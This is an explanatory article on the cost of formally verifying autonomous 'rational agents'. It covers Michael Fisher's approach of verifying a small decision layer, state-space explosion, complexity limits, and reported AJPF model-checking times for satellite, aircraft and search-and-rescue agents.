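# The cost of formal verification and how it grows with the size of the verified agent

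## Rational agents, formal verification and the claim about size

Formal verification means showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have used it on processor hardware, compilers, operating-system kernels, railway controls and pacemakers. It is expensive, and the cost rises with the size of the system being verified. For software that makes its own decisions, some researchers propose putting the important decisions in one small program, the "rational agent", and verifying that program while the rest of the system grows.

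Michael Fisher, a computer scientist then at the University of Liverpool, is one of the main developers of this approach. He explained it in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview published on 9 May 2014 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Muehlhauser asked how transparent such agents would remain as they grew. Fisher replied that the high-level rules stay relatively transparent even as their number increases, but that the methods of proof and analysis "do not scale so well". He therefore intended to keep the agent as small as possible. Formal verification is quite costly, he said, "so any verification of very large agents is likely to be infeasible".

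MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) had already suggested that a logic-based AI with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes. It then raised the case of 100,000 rules against 100,000 nodes. At that scale one can at least query the network about a particular statement, which the rules may not allow. Fisher did not accept the equal numbers, because he hoped that a symbolic language would reduce the 100,000 rules to 1,000, or even 100, while the network kept its 100,000 nodes. He gave no example of such a reduction and put no figure on "very large".

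Fisher's advice to verify only a small part of the system was already common practice. MIRI quotes Bowen and Hinchey, who wrote in 1995 that most successful projects apply formal methods only to critical portions of a system. Even in CICS, a well-known showcase for formal methods, the developers applied them to only about a tenth of the system. Fisher added a view about which part to verify and a way of building the system so that it has such a part.

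### Specifications, tests and proofs

A specification is the precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must do or never do. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, took one from the British Rules of the Air, which require two aircraft approaching head-on, in danger of collision, each to turn right. For the software pilot of an unmanned aircraft they wrote:

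$$\Box(\mathbf{B}\,\text{objectIsApproaching} \Rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\text{direction(right)})$$

The box means "at every future moment", **B** means "the agent believes" and the arrow means "if, then". The formula leaves out the danger of collision, which makes it stricter than the English rule. A proof would establish whether the program satisfies the formula. Validation is needed to check whether the formula matches the rule and whether the rule meets people's needs. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) borrows the software engineer Barry Boehm's distinction between verification, which checks whether one is building the product right, and validation, which checks whether one is building the right product.

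Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the results with the requirement. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) made the classic objection that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. He had in mind cases like a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such integers, and trying them all at a million multiplications a second would take about 570 years. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that tests do amount to a proof if the inputs are finite in number and every one is tried. The only obstacle to proving the multiplier correct this way is therefore the number of cases, which is also the source of much of the cost of automated verification.

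Model checking is the automatic exploration of every reachable state of a system, or of a model of it, to test a specification. For example, a lift's door can be open or closed and its cabin moving or still, which gives four combinations. The lift starts closed and still, and from there it may open its door or start moving. An open door must close before anything else happens, and a moving cabin must stop. Following these rules, a model checker finds three reachable states, and "open and moving" is not among them. If a programming error lets the door open while the cabin moves, the checker returns the sequence that leads there, which nobody has to think of beforehand: closed and still, closed and moving, open and moving. Luckcuck counts this automation as the method's great advantage and names two overheads, building the specification and "state space explosion", in which there are too many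 states to search.

The lift has few states, but a program that starts a counter at zero and adds two forever has infinitely many, so it is impossible to explore them all. People can instead write a proof in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, which is software that checks every step. To show that the counter is always even, one proves that zero is even and that adding two to an even number gives an even number, which covers every state. Evenness here is an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. This invariant is obvious, but in a real program somebody usually has to find it, which can take considerable work. Tools automate part of the work. Luckcuck cites a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground rover keeps its distance from obstacles, in which the prover carried out 85% of the steps automatically.

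Automatic solvers take a logical formula and search for values that make it true. Suppose a program returns *x* if *x* > *y* and otherwise returns *y*, and its specification requires a result at least as large as both. The solver searches for a pair of integers that breaks this requirement. Such a pair would need both *x* > *y* and *x* < *y* in the first branch, or both *x* ≤ *y* and *y* < *x* in the second. Neither is possible, so the program is correct for all integers. If both branches returned *x*, the solver could find the counterexample *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Dafny, a program verifier, generates such formulas from a program and its specification and passes them to a solver called Z3. Luckcuck reports that Farrell and colleagues used Dafny to verify three safety properties of a grasping algorithm for a robotic arm that collects debris in orbit.

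### The agent and the layers beneath it

Engineers want to know what ordinary software does and when. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that when software makes its own choices, engineers also need to know why. A neural network can act autonomously, but the reasons for its actions are often opaque. A rational agent is a decision-making program with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, which give the reasons for its choices. These are stored as data structures. A belief is a statement, possibly incomplete or false, about the agent, other agents or the surroundings. A goal is a statement that the agent is to make true, and an intention is a goal that it is actively pursuing with a selected plan. Researchers call this design "belief-desire-intention", where desires are the long-term goals.

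Plans connect an agent's goals and beliefs to its actions. In an example plan from Fisher, Dennis and Webster, an agent that has the goal of eating, and believes that it has money but no food, adopts the goal of going to the shop. Once it has achieved that goal, it buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. A programmer writes a set of such plans, and the agent's interpreter repeatedly takes in new information, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out the next step. Anyone can find out why the agent went to the shop by looking at the goal and the two beliefs that triggered the plan.

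"Buy food" is a single step in the agent's plan, but carrying it out may take a long time, and the agent delegates that work to other components. This is the principle of a hybrid architecture, in which a rational agent makes the high-level decisions and separate components handle sensing, planning and control. Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide the architecture into layers. The bottom layer is the sensors, motors and other hardware, which engineers test in real surroundings. The next is continuous control, such as an aircraft's autopilot, which engineers can study through mathematical analysis and simulation. The agent is the top layer and the only one for which they propose formal verification. Once the agent has chosen a destination, the autopilot flies the aircraft there, and the agent has nothing to decide until the destination changes or something goes wrong.

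The agent can stay small because it receives little information. It rarely uses exact sensor values. A lower layer may hold a satellite's coordinates as real numbers and pass up only whether the satellite is near enough to its path. Even planning can be done outside the agent. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Fisher placed the planning components in separate low-level modules, which the agent calls before it chooses among the plans they produce. The complexity remains in these lower levels, and some other method has to deal with it.

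An alternative is to describe the whole machine as one hybrid automaton, a set of discrete states, each with its own equations for how physical quantities change. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) object in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that this scales badly as the decisions become more complex. The physical values possible in one state depend on the values the system had when it entered that state, which depend on the previous state, so a checker often has to analyze the whole system at once.

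It is hard to say how common hybrid architectures were in 2014. Fisher told Muehlhauser that he had only anecdotal evidence, from conversations with aerospace and car industry engineers, that their use was increasing. The idea has lasted among its proponents. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, give the executive decisions of a nuclear inspection robot to a belief-desire-intention agent and restrict machine learning to narrower functions such as classifying images. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, still describe the choice as a compromise, because symbolic approaches are often easier to verify while learning-based approaches typically scale better. Fisher and Dennis both took part in the workshop behind that report, so it is better evidence of what researchers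 in the field think than of what industry does.

### From what happens to what the agent believes

Separating the agent in the design does not yet allow anyone to verify it alone. The usual safety requirement is about the world:

$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad}$$

It says that nothing bad ever happens, and to prove it one needs a model of everything that could make something bad happen: weather, motors, other people. Dennis and colleagues replace it with a requirement on the agent's beliefs:

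$$\Box\,\mathbf{B}_{agent}\,\neg\text{bad}$$

They gloss this as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but the formula is stronger and requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no information either way would satisfy the gloss, $\Box\neg\mathbf{B}_{agent}\,\text{bad}$, but not the formula. The property language of their model checker applies **B** only to simple statements with no "not" inside, so one can write the gloss in it directly but not the formula. Requirements that something good will eventually happen change in the same way, from $\Diamond\,\text{good}$ to $\Diamond\,\mathbf{B}_{agent}\,\text{good}$.

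To check the agent, the researchers first read its program to find its possible percepts, the pieces of information it may receive from its sensors or from other components. The model checker then supplies these percepts in every combination and explores what the agent does in each case. This is an over-approximation, a simplified model that allows everything the real environment can do, and possibly more. An agent that passes the check would therefore also pass in the real environment. A failure may depend on a combination of percepts that would never occur, in which case the researchers can state an explicit assumption that rules it out.

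Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. This result holds even if the sensors miss someone under the rubble. If we also assume that the sensors detect people accurately and the motors work, it follows that the robot finds the human or the area really is empty. Because this assumption is explicit, sensor specialists can examine it by their own methods. The researchers also use compositional verification, which proves properties of the parts separately and deduces a property of the whole from them. When a second robot is added to lift the rubble, they check each robot's program separately, then deduce what the pair will do from the two results and a statement about the reliability of their radio link.

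Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend such a guarantee on two grounds. First, no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can say for certain what an action will lead to. Second, people already judge human operators this way. A pilot who takes all the available information into account and competently picks the safest option has behaved safely, even if the flight ends badly. Certification usually assumes that the pilot means well, whereas one can inspect an agent's intentions. Verification also finds mistakes. In a satellite-control program, failed attempts at a proof exposed a bug that could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

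The new requirement is much weaker than the old one. A robot with a dead smoke sensor never comes to believe there is a fire, so it satisfies $\Box\neg\mathbf{B}\,\text{fire}$ even when the building is on fire. The authors accept this limitation. Their guarantees cover the system's decisions but not its effects, and a separate analysis has to establish how accurate the beliefs are. Luckcuck likewise notes that the checks assume correct sensors, and suggests also monitoring the system as it runs.

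### Cost, growth and the measure of size

Leaving out the world saves a great deal of modelling, but the model checker must then work through all combinations of percepts, which Dennis and colleagues acknowledge "gives rise to a large state space". They also prefer to check the agent's actual program rather than a model of it, which removes the risk that the two differ but is typically much slower. Even a small agent can therefore take substantial resources to verify, and Fisher's remark to Muehlhauser leaves open which resources are needed. They include machine time for searching and skilled labour for writing specifications and finding invariants, which a faster computer does little to reduce.

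How the computation needed for formal verification grows with size matters at least as much as the amount needed. If it grows in proportion to size, verifying only a tenth of a system saves nine tenths of the computation, which helps but is unlikely to make an infeasible verification feasible. If each addition multiplies the computation, a modest reduction in size can turn an infeasible search into one that finishes in an afternoon, which makes the case for a small agent much stronger.

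An agent's size can be measured in several ways. Fisher counted rules, but one could also count percepts, lines of code or the length of the specification. A neural network has no rules, so the natural measure is its number of parameters, the values adjusted in training. These measures can disagree. An agent with 100 rules and 20 independent yes-or-no percepts has about a million possible input combinations each time it reads its inputs, while one with 1,000 rules and five such percepts has 32. The specification can also grow while the agent stays the same. Fisher's example, in the interview with Muehlhauser, was the requirement that a robot, when asked, should reply within 30 seconds with a probability of at least 80%. Adding what the robot must believe and intend gives a property that combines logics of time, probability, belief and intention, a combination he said researchers had not yet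 studied in great detail. Cutting 100,000 rules to 100 would make an agent much easier to read, but it would not reduce the number of input combinations if the 100 rules still depended on the same percepts.

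## Theory: how the cases to be checked multiply

Each yes-or-no percept doubles the number of situations an agent may face. One percept gives two situations, two give four, and *n* independent percepts give $2^n$. A model checker that tried every combination at one millisecond each would need these times for a single reading of the inputs:

| Yes-or-no percepts | Combinations | Time at 1 ms each |
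|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 12 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 35 years |

Adding ten percepts multiplies the time by 1,024. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore check an agent with about ten more percepts in the same time, whether the agent started with 20 or 200.

An agent reads its inputs repeatedly, so the possible histories multiply even faster. Twenty percepts and three readings give $2^{60}$ histories, about 10¹⁸. A model checker avoids most of this work by storing the states it has already visited. If two histories leave the agent with the same beliefs, goals and intentions, the agent can do the same things afterwards, so the checker needs to continue from only one of them. With *S* possible states of the agent's memory, there are at most $S \times 2^n$ cases. But *S* can be large too, because *m* independent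 yes-or-no beliefs allow $2^m$ memory states, and this multiplication causes the state explosion.

Components that run in parallel have the same effect. If each of *n* processes has *m* states, the whole system may have $m^n$ (*Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems*, 2017). The length of a system's description is the sum of the sizes of its components, while the number of states is up to their product (Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, 2002). Ten components with ten states each can be described with 100 states, but they have up to 10¹⁰ combinations, which would take nearly four months to check at a millisecond each. An eleventh component adds ten states to the description and raises the time to more than three years. These figures are upper limits, because components that constrain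 one another reach fewer combinations, just as the lift reaches only three of its four.

Fisher gave this as a reason for keeping the agent small, telling Muehlhauser that by dealing only with high-level decisions he aimed to "avoid handling the vast state-space of the whole system". Suppose the agent has 1,000 states and the rest of the machine has a billion, so that together they have up to a trillion. If the checker replaces the rest of the machine with every combination of ten true-or-false percepts, about a million cases remain. With 30 percepts there are about a trillion, and the separation saves nothing. The strategy therefore needs both a small agent and a narrow interface between the agent and the other layers.

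### Why the number of rules is a poor measure

A delivery robot has two percepts, "battery low" and "obstacle ahead", and a rule that it stops at obstacles. A second rule is then added: if the battery is low and there is no obstacle, go to the charger. The number of input combinations is still four, but a third percept, "door open", would double it to eight. A new rule can add states if it records something new, such as the belief that the robot has already visited the charger, because the robot may then be in each of its old situations with or without that belief. A rule can also remove states. If the robot shuts down for good at the first obstacle, it can no longer reach any state that requires it to keep running after that.

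A program with 100,000 rules could therefore be easy or practically impossible to check. A rule can require a percept to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, so 11 percepts allow 3¹¹ = 177,147 different conditions. A program could thus have 100,000 different rules but only 2¹¹ = 2,048 input combinations. Even at one second per combination, checking them all would take about 34 minutes. By contrast, 100 rules that each test a different percept have 2¹⁰⁰ input combinations, which would take on the order of 10¹⁹ years to check at a millisecond each. If those rules never affect one another, one can quickly check each rule separately, but rules usually do affect one another in a program that makes a single decision.

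Fisher's hoped-for reduction from 100,000 rules to 100 would still help. If the time per case is proportional to the number of rules, the check would run 1,000 times faster, but ten additional percepts would cancel that gain.

### Decidability and complexity

No automatic method can verify programs in general. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever returns the number 1. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then returns 1. The new program returns 1 exactly if *P* finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes, which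 Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular ones, such as the counter that stays even. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. If a program has finitely many states, a checker can in principle visit them all, so Dennis and colleagues assume that each run of their agents passes through only finitely many different states.

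For finite systems the question is how long the search takes. Formulas built from □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") belong to linear temporal logic, which describes single runs of a system. Demri and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Lichtenstein and Pnueli that a checker can test such a formula in time

$$O(|S| \times 2^{|\varphi|})$$

Here |*S*| is the size of the state graph, with every state and transition written out, and |*φ*| is the length of the formula. The checker first builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that would break the requirement. This automaton can have about $2^{|\varphi|}$ states, and the checker searches for a run that both it and the system allow. Doubling the graph doubles the time, and each symbol added to the formula may double it too. People often say that model checking takes linear time because it is linear in the size of the graph, and formulas are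 usually short while graphs are huge. But the size of the graph is itself exponential in the number of the program's variables, as *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) points out.

Also in 1985, Sistla and Clarke proved that model checking for linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows only polynomially (as a fixed power of the input's size), however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and most computer scientists expect that no algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time.

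When the input is a full state graph, the difficulty comes from the formula. When the input is a list of components, even checking whether the system can get from one configuration to another is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm needs little memory for this, since it only has to store one state per component, but it may have to go through an enormous number of configurations. Using an easier logic does not help much. Computation tree logic (CTL), which describes the branching futures open to a system, can be checked in time linear in both the graph and the formula, but Demri and colleagues give its complexity as PSPACE-complete when the input is a list of components.

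Demri and colleagues also asked whether the steep growth in running time could be limited to the number of components, *k*. For any fixed *k* there is an algorithm that takes time of order $n^k$, where *n* is the total size of the components. With ten components and time proportional to $n^{10}$, doubling the size of each component multiplies the time by 1,024. A better algorithm would take time $f(k) \times n^c$, where *c* does not depend on *k*. They found that such an algorithm very probably does not exist for any of the problems they studied.

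*On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking* (2010) shows that model checking for systems of concurrent components remains PSPACE-hard even after preprocessing the system or the formula. Even a long initial analysis of an agent therefore does not, in general, make each new requirement quick to check.

Physical quantities can make the problem undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) examines when this happens. One of its examples is a tank whose water level falls by 2 to 4 cm per second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 cm per second with it in the other. For automata of this type, an algorithm can decide in polynomial memory which states are reachable, provided that the automaton never compares two variables that change at different rates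 and resets a variable whenever its rate changes. If either condition is dropped, the problem is undecidable. Even in a system of ordinary clocks, adding a single stopwatch, a variable that either runs at normal speed or stands still, makes the problem undecidable.

The second condition is very restrictive. The water level does not jump when someone turns a valve, so the algorithm does not cover even the tank, taken literally. One tank is simple enough to analyze by hand, but no general method handles every system that could be built from such parts.

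Dennis and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for taking the decisions out of the hybrid automaton. They add that tools for linear hybrid automata, a widely used class, handle complex decisions poorly. An inference that a program would make in one step becomes a chain of separate states, and the tool may split each state again for every range of physical values the system can have when it enters that state. Checking an agent with finitely many states and no continuous variables is decidable. The problem is still hard, since it is PSPACE-complete, but a checker with enough time will finish.

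### Requirements that combine several logics

Fisher's robot should reply within 30 seconds with a probability of at least 80%. Checking this requires a model with clocks and a probability on each transition, and the checker has to calculate a probability instead of looking for one bad state. *Model Checking for Probabilistic Timed Automata*, by Norman, Parker and Sproston, surveys techniques that can find, for instance, the maximum probability that an airbag fails to deploy within 0.02 seconds. Fisher's more demanding version concerns the probability that the robot believes the request has been made and then intends to reply in time. In 2014 he told Muehlhauser that his group could verify either agents or probabilities and was still working on verifying both together.

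How much work belief adds to checking depends on how belief is defined. In Dennis and colleagues' checker, an agent believes a statement if its program stores the statement or can derive it, so the checker only has to look this up in the program. Many logics of knowledge use a more demanding definition, in which an agent knows a statement if it is true in every state the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. A checker must then compare states with one another.

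Fisher had obtained fairly encouraging results on the problem before the interview. *Verification of Multi-agent Systems via Combined Model Checking*, by Konur, Fisher and Schewe, combines existing checkers, starting with the innermost part of a requirement and working outward. Suppose the requirement is that the robot will, with 80% probability, come to know of a request. A checker for knowledge first marks every state in which the robot knows of the request. A checker for probability then treats the mark as an ordinary label and calculates the chance of reaching a marked state. For a finite model with explicit states, the combined check takes time of the same order as the slower checker alone.

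Deduction within a combined logic is much harder. Konur and colleagues give the example of S5, a standard logic of knowledge. Deciding whether an S5 formula can be true is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. For a tight combination of two copies of S5, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time, and for three copies it is undecidable.

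Model checking combined logics can bring back the state explosion, because in the tightest form of combination the number of states in the joint model is the product of the numbers in the two separate models. Real-time checkers also work on compressed descriptions, which leave no individual states to mark, so the method in *Combined model checking for temporal, probabilistic, and real-time logics* (Konur, Fisher and Schewe, 2013) does not allow one deadline inside another. It can handle "within 10 seconds, *a* may know that *b* knows *p*", but not "within 10 seconds, *a* may know that *p* is possible within 5 seconds". The researchers reuse existing checkers because developing new ones for complex combinations is "both difficult and time consuming". Fisher's requirement is therefore harder to check mainly because the model is larger and the tools are missing, rather than because combining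 logics in itself makes the computation explode.

### Ways to shrink the search

Worst-case results concern the hardest systems of a given size, which engineers seldom build on purpose. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, verified models with more than 10²⁰ states, when methods that listed states one by one could handle only about 10⁸. They stored whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts that test one variable at a time and merge branches that continue in the same way. The formula "(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*)" has 16 combinations of values, but a diagram that tests the variables in alphabetical order contains only four tests. The order *a*, *c*, *b*, *d* requires six, and the difference grows quickly with more pairs. For 20 pairs, a diagram that tests the two variables of each pair together contains 40 tests, while one that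 tests the first variable of every pair before any of the second variables contains about two million. Using these diagrams, the checker computes the set of states reachable within one step, then within two, and stops when the set no longer grows.

Burch and colleagues tried the method on a simple processor pipeline that reads two numbers from its registers, combines them and writes back the result. With 12-bit registers, the pipeline has about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. Checking an 8-bit version that could only perform the "exclusive or" operation took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time. The diagram grew only in proportion to the number of bits, because neighbouring bit positions exchange few signals, such as the carry in an addition. Giving the addition pipeline an exclusive-or operation roughly doubled the size of the diagram. They wrote that a multiply operation would soon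 have made the diagram unmanageable, because much more information passes between bit positions. Dijkstra's multiplier is therefore hard to check with this method as well as by testing.

Exclusive-or and multiplication each add one instruction, but they don't take the same amount of computation to check. Burch and colleagues say that their method does not improve the worst case. It succeeds when the system has a regular structure that binary decision diagrams can exploit, and this can't be determined from the number of states or the complexity class. One usually has to run the checker to learn how much computation a particular agent will require.

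Partial-order reduction helps when components act independently. If ten components can each take one step in any order with the same result, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, which pass through 1,024 different states. The checker can follow just one order, which passes through 11 states, as long as the requirement does not depend on what happens in between. Burch and colleagues note that this does not help with synchronous systems, whose parts all move at once. The method should help with a team of agents but do little for one agent that reads all its percepts together, because different combinations of percepts are different situations, not the same events in another order.

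Abstraction merges states that differ only in ways irrelevant to the requirement. Three temperature sensors with 1,000 possible readings each have a billion combinations, but only eight if the agent just needs to know whether each reading is too high. Choosing what to leave out is the hard part. Dennis and colleagues, who use a coarse over-approximation, observe that a coarse abstraction may be very far from the real system, while a detailed one often produces models that are still very hard to analyze.

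In bounded model checking, a solver searches for a run of limited length that breaks the requirement. *From Quantified CTL to QBF* (2019) describes how this search reduces to checking whether a logical formula can be true. The method is good at finding faults that show up early, such as the lift that moves with its door open after two steps. But if the solver finds nothing within 100 steps, a fault that takes 101 may remain. The search proves that the requirement holds only if one can also show that no fault needs a longer run.

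### Finding a proof and checking one

A requirement can be established without checking all $2^n$ combinations. Suppose a robot with 40 percepts must never move while it perceives an obstacle, and its program begins with an instruction that halts the robot and skips everything else if it perceives one. Checking every combination would take 35 years at a millisecond each. A proof needs only that first instruction, because the other 39 percepts make no difference once the robot perceives an obstacle. However, a person or program has to notice that the first instruction is enough.

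When a proof is not obvious, finding it takes more work than checking it. If ten moves are possible at every step and a proof takes 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider, but a proof assistant that receives the finished proof has only 20 steps to check. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can find a proof for every correct program, but checking a written proof always finishes. Likewise, once somebody has found an invariant, a solver can often check it without help.

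Some finite systems may have no proof of correctness much shorter than an exhaustive search. If every correct finite system had a short proof that an algorithm could check quickly, PSPACE would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Where a short proof does exist, its author need not be reliable, because the proof assistant rejects any proof with a wrong step.

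## Controlled runs: model checking programmed agents

Complexity theory gives upper limits on the number of states, but a particular agent may reach far fewer. Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues have used Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) to measure how many states some real agent programs reach and how long the search takes. AJPF, a model checker for belief-desire-intention agents, executes the agent's own program in every way it could run.

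### How AJPF runs an agent

The researchers write their agents in a language called Gwendolen. A Java interpreter executes the agent program, and the interpreter runs on a special virtual machine from Java PathFinder, a model checker developed at NASA. This virtual machine records a backtrack point wherever the program makes a random choice and later returns there to try the other options, whereas an ordinary virtual machine runs the program only once.

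Dennis and colleagues replace the agent's sensors with a short Java program that draws a random set of percepts each time the agent acts. An ordinary run would use one set, but AJPF searches every possible set as a separate branch. They limit the number of branches by assuming that reasoning takes no time, so percepts change only when the agent acts. The check therefore does not cover cases where new information arrives while the agent is deliberating. If there are several agents, a scheduler chooses which one moves next.

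Suppose the requirement is that whenever an aircraft's agent believes an object is approaching, it believes it is turning right. AJPF lists the two belief statements in this requirement and checks each against the agent's data after every step of the interpreter. Requirements can also involve the agent's goals, intentions and last action. AJPF pairs the program's states with those of the requirement's automaton to form a combined automaton. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains that AJPF builds this automaton piece by piece during the search, which makes the check more efficient. The published state counts are counts of these pairs, so they depend on the requirement as well as the agent.

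Dennis, Fisher and colleagues called AJPF "relatively slow" when they presented it. The main reason is that a single step of the agent, which can be one transition in a model, can take a great many Java instructions, because the interpreter has to match plans, deduce beliefs and update its data. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, checked a Gwendolen program of 36 plans for an unmanned aircraft against three of the Rules of the Air. AJPF took minutes or hours, while the general-purpose checkers SPIN and PRISM took milliseconds on models of a similar aircraft. Those models were simpler, so the comparison exaggerates how much longer it takes to check real code. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, quote an early comparison on a single property, which took 65 seconds to check in SPIN and nine hours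 in AJPF, about 500 times as long.

Evidence about the actual program can be worth the delay when an agent needs certification. Luckcuck and colleagues note that the check happens before the agent is in use, so it does not slow the agent down.

### A satellite with failing thrusters

The best-known AJPF timings come from an agent program that controls a satellite in low Earth orbit. The satellite has to move to its place in a formation and stay there. It has three thrusters, each with two fuel lines, and if one line breaks the agent can switch to the other. The agent may perceive that it is close to a position, that it has a plan for reaching one, that a thruster is broken, or which fuel line a thruster is using. Its developers wrote the program without verification in mind.

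In the journal version of their paper, published in 2014, Dennis and colleagues give these results for a laptop with a 2.8 GHz dual-core processor:

| Thrusters that may fail | Yes-or-no percepts | Possible sets of percepts | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 33 | 12 s |
| One | 4 | 16 | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s |
| Three | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The percept counts come from the inputs the researchers list for each run. Without failures, the agent can perceive only that it is close to the middle of the line and that it has a plan for getting there. Each thruster that may fail adds two percepts, "broken" and "using the first fuel line".

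The preprint has a later date (2018), but its runs used an older version of the operating system. In it, Dennis and colleagues report 10 seconds for the first run and 2,890 states in 7 minutes 19 seconds for the second. The third row is identical in both versions of the paper, so they probably did not repeat that run.

Allowing three thrusters to fail multiplied the verification time by almost 400. The number of states did not grow in proportion to the number of percept sets. Allowing the first thruster to fail multiplied the sets by four and the states by 83, while allowing the other two to fail multiplied the sets by another 16 and the states by only another six.

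The three runs checked different requirements, so they don't isolate the effect of size. Without failures, the agent had to eventually believe that it was holding its position, provided that it received plans and they worked. The run with one unreliable thruster kept this conclusion but added two assumptions: that switching fuel lines repairs the thruster, and that a breakage never forces the agent to abort. The run with three unreliable thrusters dropped these two assumptions and weakened the conclusion, so that the agent had to either reach its position or believe that a thruster was broken. AJPF can abandon a branch as soon as something that must "eventually" happen has happened, so the weaker requirement may have reduced the search considerably. The table shows that including failures takes much more computation, but it doesn't establish a rate of growth.

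The researchers also wanted to prove the stronger conclusion for all three thrusters. This would have needed eight assumptions instead of four, and the automaton became too large to build in reasonable time, so they proved it only for failures of one thruster. The obstacle was the length of the requirement, since the agent's program was the same in both cases.

Even the largest run used only a small part of the agent's possible inputs. The program has eight names for positions (one of which is "none"), three thrusters and two fuel lines per thruster. Allowing all of these would give 25 yes-or-no percepts and about 33.6 million combinations. Dennis and colleagues write that the number of combinations gets very large "even with relatively few perceptions", so they restricted the inputs by hand in most experiments. This is the simplest way to save time, but it narrows what each proof covers.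 The tables make these limits clear. For example, a proof about the middle of the line does not cover a satellite sent to its left end.

Checking nevertheless exposed mistakes that testing had missed. The team had tested the program in a simulation, where a "gremlin" agent broke hardware at chosen moments, and in a laboratory, where people pushed physical satellites off course. AJPF then revealed that the agent lacked plans for some rapid changes. In one case, the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster it had repaired reported a fault again. The researchers added plans for these cases.

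To test whether AJPF could find mistakes, Webster and colleagues planted one in their aircraft program. They removed the rule that avoiding a collision takes priority over navigation, so the aircraft began turning right to avoid an object and then turned left to follow its route. AJPF found the mistake when it checked the rule about turning right.

### Why the time does not follow the number of states

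A separate agent, the leader, assigns four satellites to places in a line or a square. Its only inputs in these runs were four possible messages, one from each satellite, reporting that it was holding its position. That makes 16 sets of inputs, the same number as for the satellite with one unreliable thruster.

Dennis and colleagues checked that the leader never believes it has given one satellite two places at once. This took 25 minutes for 2,751 states, whereas the check with one unreliable thruster took 9 minutes for 2,754. A check that the leader can move the satellites from a square into a line took 65 minutes for only 3,333 states, or about 1.2 seconds per state. Checking the satellite with three unreliable thrusters took less than 0.3 seconds per state, and checking a cruise-control agent in the same paper took about 0.06.

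The leader's results also depended on the requirement being checked. With the same program and messages, AJPF explored 1,381 states to show that the satellites eventually form a line if they all respond, half as many as for the requirement about two places. That requirement is shorter, but it has to hold at every moment, so the checker cannot stop when a desired event occurs.

Dennis and colleagues explain the differences in time per state by the amount of reasoning the agent does. Gwendolen lets an agent deduce beliefs from chains of rules, in the style of the programming language Prolog, and the checker has to carry out these deductions whenever it generates a new state. Their search-and-rescue robot gives a cleaner test of this than the satellite. They checked the same requirement each time, the one about when the robot may leave, and changed only the size of the grid it searches:

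| Grid | States | Time | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 52 | 31 s | 0.6 s |
| 4 × 4 | 87 | 1 min 38 s | 1.1 s |
| 5 × 5 | 132 | 4 min 48 s | 2.2 s |
| 6 × 6 | 187 | 14 min 6 s | 4.5 s |

The largest grid has four times as many squares as the smallest. Checking it involved 3.6 times as many states but took 27 times as long. At each step the robot works out which squares it has not yet visited and whether the whole area is empty, and this takes longer on a larger grid. Dennis and colleagues attribute the increase to Gwendolen's implementation rather than AJPF, so a better interpreter might remove much of it. Still, the check took longer when the robot had more to remember, even though it had the same plans in every run and perceived only whether there was a human in its square.

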